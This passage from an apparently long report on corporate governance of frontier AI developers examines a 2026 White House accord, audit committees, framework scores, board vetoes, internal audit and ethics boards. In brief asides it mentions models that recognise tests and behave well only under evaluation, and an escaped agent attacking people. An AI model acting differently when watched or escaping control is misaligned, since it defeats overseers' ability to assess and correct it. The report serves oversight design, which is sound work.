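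OpenAI also divides the oversight between companies. OpenAI OpCo LLC, an operating company, is responsible for complying with California's law. OpenAI Ireland Limited provides the models in the EU, and its directors oversee systemic risk "for EU purposes". Presumably they could refuse to offer a model in Europe, but they would have no obvious way to stop a training run in the United States, and the parent company could replace them if they tried. This arrangement may satisfy the code, but it leaves the formal overseers far from the people who train the models.

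OpenAI's lawyers manage changes to the legal framework and present material updates to the SSC and the Irish board "for oversight", which sounds weaker than asking for approval. The directors could reasonably ask for a comparison of the two frameworks that marks every safeguard found only in the voluntary one, because management can drop those safeguards with the least legal risk.

### The White House Accord

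On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six technology executives signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI. The chief executive of Microsoft and the founder of Amazon attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

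The accord sets out four layers of control. First, the company monitors its models during training and deployment for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and unintended access to other systems. Second, an internal team checks that the monitoring works and that staff fix any problems. Third, an outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment. Fourth, an "independent committee of the board of directors" (quoted in The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*) receives reports from the teams and auditors and makes sure the company deals with what they find.

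The fourth layer demands more of a board than anything in the state laws. The committee has to see that problems get fixed, which is monitoring in the full sense of ISO/IEC 38500. The accord also covers training, so it could have applied to the Hugging Face tests. But it does not specify how soon bad news must reach the directors or give them a vote on whether to continue a run.

Under Delaware law, a board creates its own committees. An executive can recommend one, but Amodei and Brockman could not create one by signing a document at the White House. Until a company's directors pass a resolution, the fourth layer is a promise by its executives about what the board will do.

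Some of the companies may already have a suitable committee, such as Anthropic's safety and risk committee or OpenAI's SSC. The accord does not define independence, so OpenAI can argue that the SSC is independent even though it shares members with the PBC's board. Alphabet and Meta could expand the role of committees that already handle risk. But a committee busy with accounts and privacy cases might give model safety as little time as Boeing's audit committee gave aircraft safety.

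If the internal team both fixes the controls and certifies that they work, it is reviewing itself. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) treats the team's work as a specialised form of internal auditing and sets out the main choices for a company: whether to audit single models, whole systems or the governance around them, whether to use its own staff or outsiders, how often to audit, and how much secret information to share. Auditing a single model gives the most direct view of its dangerous abilities, but might miss a failure like OpenAI's in July, when the on-call staff and their leaders did not have the same information.

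### The audit committee after Enron

The fourth layer resembles the audit committee that listed American companies have had to maintain since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Congress passed the Act after accounting frauds at Enron, an energy company, and WorldCom, a telephone company. Enron already had an audit committee, chaired by a former accounting professor and business-school dean. In 2000 Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work, so Andersen risked losing both fees if it objected too strongly.

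Sarbanes-Oxley therefore gave the audit committee power over the auditor. Its members must be directors who take no consulting or similar fees from the company. They hire the auditor, set its pay and settle its disagreements with management, and they can hire their own advisers at the company's expense. The Act also restricts the other services an auditor may sell to the same client and created a public board to inspect audit firms.

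| Question | Audit committee of a listed company | Safety committee under the accord |
|---|---|---|
| Who may serve? | Directors who meet a legal test of independence | "Independent" directors, with no definition |
| Who hires the outside auditor? | The committee | The company |
| What does the auditor test against? | Established accounting and auditing rules | Standards the companies have yet to write |
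| Who inspects the auditor? | A public oversight board | Nobody |
| What happens if the company ignores the rules? | Fines or delisting; prison for some false certifications | Nothing under the accord |

Reuters' *Des responsables de l'administration américaine ont rencontré jeudi les signataires de l'accord* gives stock-market tickers for all the signatories except OpenAI, with SpaceX in place of its subsidiary xAI. The five companies with tickers should therefore already have audit committees that meet the legal test, and they could apply the same test to their safety committees. This would help at Anthropic, because Nasdaq's exemption for controlled companies does not cover the audit committee.

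The analogy is limited because a financial auditor mostly checks statements about money a company has already earned or spent, while a safety evaluator has to judge how a model will behave in situations nobody has tried. Some models also seem to recognise when they are being tested. A favourable safety report therefore deserves less confidence than a clean audit. Directors can compensate by asking what the evaluator could not test and by repeating the assessment after the model or its environment changes.

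### Deadlines, auditors and critics

The accord sets no penalties and names no agency to supervise compliance, as Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out. A company that falsely told customers it had the four layers might still face a deception claim under existing consumer or securities law. The accord leaves open whether Congress should eventually turn its terms into law.

The administration has tried to hold the companies to a timetable. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force adopted a charter in October. On December 3, administration officials met the signatories and set their first deadlines. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form the internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that by January 31,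 2027, each company is to have minimum internal standards and "will aim to" have its board committee meet to review compliance.

Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's view that the meeting gave the agreement more weight. But the deadlines are in a poor order. A company may hire its auditor a month before its board committee meets, so management would probably choose the firm, agree the fee and decide what it examines. Sarbanes-Oxley took those choices away from management. The auditor may also start before the company has set the minimum standards the audit is supposed to test. A board could correct both problems by holding the committee's first meeting in December and making the auditor's appointment the first item.

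Avani Desai, chief executive of the assessment firm Schellman, objects that the accord does not establish who is qualified to assess a developer or how to handle conflicts of interest (Desai, 2026, *Schellman CEO*). One company could hire a firm that had helped design its safeguards and ask it to check only a few of them, another could pay for a thorough examination, and both would have kept their promise. She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties and independent review of the assessors' work.

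Schellman sells accredited AI assessments, so it would probably gain from the standards she proposes, but her description of the gap is accurate. Business Standard's *US AI accord* also notes that the accord establishes no common auditor or testing method. California has started to fill the gap with new laws on validating AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring. In the meantime, a board committee can ask a prospective auditor what else it sells to the company and reject any firm that built the controls it would check.

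Two law professors with no obvious commercial interest made a broader complaint. MercoPress' *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026) reports that Kimberlee Weatherall of the University of Sydney told the BBC that the accord lets companies "define what counts as safety", and that Jeannie Paterson of the University of Melbourne warned that self-regulation could produce "only minimal safeguards". The signatories were much more positive. Pichai called the accord "historic and consequential", but a company facing stricter laws has an interest in praising a voluntary alternative.

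The professors' objection applies most strongly to the standards, because the companies have agreed to develop them together at regular meetings and may choose weak ones. A board committee can adopt a stricter standard for its own company without anyone else's consent. Cooperation also carries legal risk. Plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits alleging that the developers coordinated to slow the pace of AI, and the law firm Crowell & Moring expects the meetings to raise similar concerns. Directors should therefore know what their executives have agreed with competitors.

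The FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, contains many of the accord's principles, including strong corporate governance and outside evaluation. The task force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the start of February 2027. If Congress required the board committee, directors who ignored an auditor's warning could no longer argue that the committee was voluntary, and stockholders could cite a specific legal duty in an oversight claim.

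## Who should make the final decision: twelve frameworks and the arguments

The White House Accord would send safety reports to a board committee, but it leaves open who makes the final decision on a training run or a release. Developers address this in their frontier safety frameworks, often vaguely. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* and found that most describe little or no role for directors.

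### How the study scored the frameworks

Researchers at SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, carried out the study. They took their standard from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking, and turned it into 65 criteria in four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governance. A framework scores 0 per cent on a criterion if it never mentions the subject, 25 if it covers it partly and with few details, and 100 only if the passage is exemplary. Tentative wording such as "we may consider" scores lower than a commitment such as "we will".

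The totals were low, with a median of 18 per cent. Anthropic scored highest at 34, followed by OpenAI at 33, and the Canadian developer Cohere scored lowest at 8. A company that copied the best passage on each criterion from the twelve frameworks would have scored 54 per cent overall and 75 on governance, where the median was 20. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the gap between the median and this combined score is largest in governance because risk committees and internal auditors are long established elsewhere, so developers could adopt them without inventing anything.

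| Governance criterion | Best score | Companies at 10 per cent or below |
|---|---|---|
| A procedure for deciding whether to go ahead | 75 per cent | 2 of 12 |
| People who can challenge management | 50 per cent | 7 of 12 |
| An executive risk officer | 75 per cent | 8 of 12 |
| Internal audit | 50 per cent | 9 of 12 |
| A board committee that oversees risk decisions | 90 per cent | 9 of 12 |

Most companies had written down how they decide whether to go ahead, but far fewer had specified who checks the decision. On the board criterion, OpenAI and Naver, a South Korean internet company, scored 90 per cent and Anthropic scored 25 per cent. Stelling and colleagues count all three as having board-level oversight, but they also note that Anthropic's framework named no risk committee, so a stricter count would be two.

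OpenAI and Naver got the same score for quite different powers. OpenAI's framework lets the SSC review a decision and the board reverse it, while Naver's gives the decision itself to the board or its committee. If management wanted to launch a model and the directors did nothing, OpenAI's framework would allow the launch and Naver's, read literally, would not. The score therefore shows whether a company describes board oversight, but not much about who makes the final decision.

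Because the study covers only published frameworks, it can miss oversight that a company describes elsewhere or keeps private. Meta's board has an audit and risk oversight committee, but Meta was among the nine lowest-scoring companies on this criterion. So was Magic, a start-up, even though its framework requires the board's approval to change the benchmarks that signal a dangerous model. The study can also overrate a company that publishes a good policy and ignores it. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge both problems and disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third overall. The scores are more useful for finding gaps in the wording of companies' frameworks than for ranking their boards.

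### Naver and Google DeepMind

Under NAVER's *AI Safety Framework (ASF)* (2024), in the version that Stelling and colleagues quote, teams discussed the risks of AI systems in a Future AI Center. A risk management working group chose which issues to raise with the directors, and the board or its risk management committee made the final decisions. This gave the directors more formal authority than any other framework in the study, but the working group controlled their agenda and could have kept a launch from reaching them by judging it too minor to raise.

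Naver's *AI Safety Framework 2.0*, published in July 2026, keeps the board, acting through its risk management committee, as "the final decision-making body" for the safety matters it covers. It no longer explains how a matter reaches the committee. Naver also loosened the rules that the directors are supposed to enforce. In 2024, it aimed to test frontier systems every three months, or sooner if performance rose sixfold, and it ruled out deploying a system in its highest risk category. The 2026 version calls for an impact assessment before launch and more evaluations afterwards for systems in that category.

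Naver says its products now combine its own models with other companies', so the danger depends on the service as well as the model. That is a reasonable argument for assessing services, but it doesn't explain why Naver dropped the outright ban. The directors who make the final decision now have no published threshold at which they must refuse.

Google DeepMind's framework is vague about who decides. Version 2.0 named three internal councils that could be involved. According to Stelling and colleagues, version 3.0 replaced them with an "appropriate governance function" and left the review of changes to the framework to "appropriate corporate governance bodies". Those bodies might include the board of Alphabet, Google DeepMind's parent company, or might consist only of executives. The general wording means Google need not amend the framework whenever it reorganises a council. But outsiders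 cannot tell who could refuse a launch, and Alphabet's directors cannot tell whether anyone is supposed to consult the board. Google DeepMind scored 12 per cent on governance. Alphabet could fix much of this by naming the risk and compliance committee it agreed to create in its 2025 settlement.

Two other results need updating. The study scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. The current version gives the board a vote on some Risk Reports, so it might score above 25 per cent. OpenAI's framework was unchanged as of September 2026, but it predates the SSC's power to halt a release, so its score does not reflect the strongest check on OpenAI's releases.

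### Executives, directors or outsiders

OpenAI and Anthropic leave final decisions to executives. OpenAI says its leadership is "responsible for all final decisions, including accepting residual risks". Neither company argues for this at length, but the usual reasons are that executives know the technology, can act quickly and are easy to hold responsible because it is clear who decided.

Naver gives the final decision to directors instead. The attorneys general of California and Delaware moved OpenAI partway in that direction by securing the SSC's power to halt releases. The main argument for a veto is that executives gain from launches. Stelling and colleagues point out that other high-risk industries separate the people who assess a risk from those who decide whether to take it, which helps stop commercial pressure from overriding safety. Schuett (2023) makes a similar argument about pauses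 in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, namely that stopping would cost a developer so much that the people involved have a strong incentive to find their safeguards adequate.

Others think no body inside a company can resist that pressure. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who voted to remove Altman in 2023, wrote in *The Economist* in May 2024 that self-governance could not reliably withstand the profit motive, and called on governments to regulate. Their opinion deserves weight because they had used the strongest power a board has and lost, but they also have a reason to blame the structure more than their own handling of the dismissal. Jackson reached a similar conclusion after OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and wants governments to assess models.

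Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, agrees that developers need outside oversight but doubts that a central regulator could adapt fast enough. He proposes that government authorise several private bodies to check developers. Developers could opt in, and those certified as meeting a heightened standard of care would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. If criminals used a model to steal $500 million, a certified developer might owe the victims nothing, while an uncertified one could face a claim for the whole sum. Directors would therefore have a financial reason to seek certification, even if they cared little about safety.

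Ball would have these bodies oversee the whole company, including its internal models and research practices. His reason is that developers update their models almost weekly, so a rule written for one model soon becomes obsolete. A certifier with that remit could also examine how well the board works. But it would not necessarily vote on each release, so someone inside the company would still have to decide whether to release a model.

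### Speed, knowledge and independence

The need for speed favours letting executives decide, especially when the decision is to stop something. No committee can meet in the 30 minutes that OpenAI allows its staff to rule out a false alarm. Given Ball's observation about weekly updates, directors also can't realistically approve every change to a model. But the argument is much weaker for starting a large training run or releasing a new flagship model, since staff plan these for weeks. Outsiders can be even slower than directors. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, published its worrying results on GPT-6 Astra 25 days after the launch.

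Executives' advantage over directors in expertise is smaller than it looks. A chief executive who approves a model that might help someone make a biological weapon usually relies on a report by specialists, as a director would. Some directors, such as Kolter and Christiano at OpenAI, may understand the tests better than many chief executives do. Executives' clearer advantage is in information, because they can question the specialists every day and they decide what the directors hear. A committee can make little use of its veto if it receives only a summary written by the people who want to launch.

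Outside evaluators have the same problem. None of the twelve frameworks commits the company to letting them write up their findings without interference. A government can demand access by law, as the European Commission now can, but a private evaluator has to negotiate for it.

Executives do worst on independence. If a delayed launch lowered Anthropic's share price by 5 per cent from the offering price, Dario Amodei would lose about $1 billion on paper, or $200 million after the charitable gifts Anthropic's leaders have pledged. He could still choose well; OpenAI's executives gave up the release of GPT-6.1 Astra at some cost to the company. But the public has to trust his character, which the next chief executive may not share.

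Directors are somewhat more independent, but they too may own shares, and if they vote on every release they may get used to approving them. Private certifiers would also have a conflict of interest, because they would compete for developers' business. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies competed for fees from the banks whose mortgage securities they rated, and gave top ratings to many bad securities. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against certifiers competing to lower their standards, but the incentive to do so would remain.

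The case for a board veto is therefore strongest for a few decisions that are hard to reverse, leave time for a board meeting and offer executives a large reward for going ahead. For ordinary updates, the harm from delay would probably outweigh the benefit of extra independence. Outside oversight can make either arrangement safer, because a certifier or a state can set a minimum standard that neither the executives nor the directors may waive. But even Ball lists tasks for which only the developer can take primary responsibility, such as monitoring how customers use a hosted model.

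### What bank supervisors ask of directors

Bank supervisors have long dealt with the concern that directors will end up doing management's work. After the 2008 crisis, American regulators placed so many detailed requirements on banks' boards that it became hard to tell a director's job from an executive's. In February 2021 the Federal Reserve issued guidance on board effectiveness for bank holding companies with at least $100 billion in assets. In the Fed's view, an effective board sets the bank's strategy and risk appetite, manages the flow of information to directors, holds senior managers accountable, supports independent risk management and internal audit, and maintains a capable membership. These responsibilities do not include approving individual loans.

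The Federal Reserve also changed where its examiners send problems. Most now go to senior management, while the board receives those that concern the directors' own responsibilities or that management fails to fix. At an AI developer, an evaluator who found one badly configured test environment would tell the head of security, and would tell the directors if the same fault turned up three months later. This sensibly protects directors' time, but it would be too slow for an agent that had already escaped, because the agent could attack someone while the evaluator waited to see whether management fixed the problem.

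A bank's board can leave more to management partly because capital rules limit how much risk the bank can take with borrowed money, and examiners monitor the largest banks all year. An AI developer's directors have much less outside help, so they have reason to supervise management more closely than a bank's directors would.

Even with that help, a bank's board can fail. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, two years after the guidance. The Federal Reserve's review found that management had not given the board adequate information about the bank's risks, and that the board had not held management accountable. The bank had gone about eight months without a chief risk officer. A board that stays out of management's work needs someone other than management to check the reports it receives.

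### Internal audit and the three lines

Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes that developers give this job to an internal audit team. In corporate governance, an internal audit team evaluates how well the company manages risk, stays independent of senior management and reports directly to the board, usually through its audit committee.

Schuett bases his proposal on the Institute of Internal Auditors' Three Lines Model, which divides the work much as the EU code does. The first line is the team that builds an AI system, the second is a risk team that challenges the builders' tests, and the third is internal audit, which takes no part in building or testing. If the chief risk officer told the directors that a system was safe to release, the head of internal audit would tell them how much to rely on that judgment.

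An auditor could look for several problems. The staff may never have tested for some dangerous ability, so the auditor could ask how they chose their tests and what other developers test for. The people who built the model may explain away a bad result, so the auditor could sit in when they discuss the results. A model may also behave well only because it recognises a test, and an auditor with enough technical skill could try to detect this. Schuett also suggests making internal audit a contact for whistleblowers, who might trust it more than a department that answers to the chief executive.

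Internal audit might have helped OpenAI's directors. In 2023 an auditor could have compared each GPT-4 feature with the Deployment Safety Board's written approvals, which Toner apparently had to request herself. Before the Hugging Face breach, an auditor could have learned that the monitoring systems did not cover the cyber evaluations. Schuett writes, however, that it is hard to tell what, if anything, internal audit would have changed about Altman's dismissal.

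Naver also has three layers, but no internal audit team. Its product teams are the first layer, its AI Safety Center is in the second, and the board itself is the third. The directors therefore depend on the AI Safety Center to assess safety work that the center also guides and supports.

Most of the evidence for internal audit comes from other industries. Schuett cites studies that link it to stronger controls and better fraud prevention, though well-run companies may simply be more likely to pay for good auditors. He also warns that it adds friction, that senior managers can capture it, and that it depends on the auditors' ability. Directors can also receive too many reports. A developer that follows the EU code, the state laws and the accord may have several auditors examining the same safeguards while nobody examines the test environments. Schuett would have internal audit coordinate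 the various auditors' work to find the gaps.

The board also has to decide what an audit covers. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic promised outside reviews about once a year but limited them to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". An auditor could confirm that staff had run every required test without asking whether the tests would detect a dangerous model. A deeper audit requires more access to secret information, which creates a security risk. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* discusses how to balance that risk against the auditors' independence. One compromise is to let employees examine the most sensitive material and have outsiders recheck a sample of their work.

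### Ethics boards and committee staff

A company could also set up a separate ethics board whose members are not directors. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) lists six jobs it might do, including advising the directors, overseeing releases and protecting whistleblowers. Depending on its powers, the ethics board might be able to delay or veto a deployment.

The record of advisory boards is discouraging. Google closed an outside advisory council in 2019, a week after announcing it, because of protests over some of its members. Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, had an ethics board for about three years. In 2022 the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting the board, and nine of the board's eleven members resigned. The resignations drew public attention to the plan, but a member can resign only once.

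An ethics board could make binding decisions, as Meta's Oversight Board does about content on Facebook and Instagram. A developer incorporated in Delaware would have to set up a similar veto over releases carefully, because people who are not directors cannot act as the board of directors. It could grant the veto by contract and let the directors end it. This would reduce the risk of the directors abdicating their duties, but it would also let them remove an ethics board whose decisions they disliked.

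Schuett and colleagues warn that teams may also assess risks less thoroughly if they expect the ethics board to catch their mistakes, which would be dangerous if its part-time members can make only a quick check. A developer with a capable board committee and a good internal audit team would probably gain little from adding an ethics board. A developer whose directors know little about AI might gain more, if the ethics board could report to them directly.

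Whichever body has the veto needs full-time staff. Ten specialists at a generous $1 million a year each would cost about 1.4 per cent of the $694 million training run in the earlier example. The committee should hire them, set their pay and decide whether to dismiss them. If the chief executive made those decisions, the specialists would be no more independent than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group.
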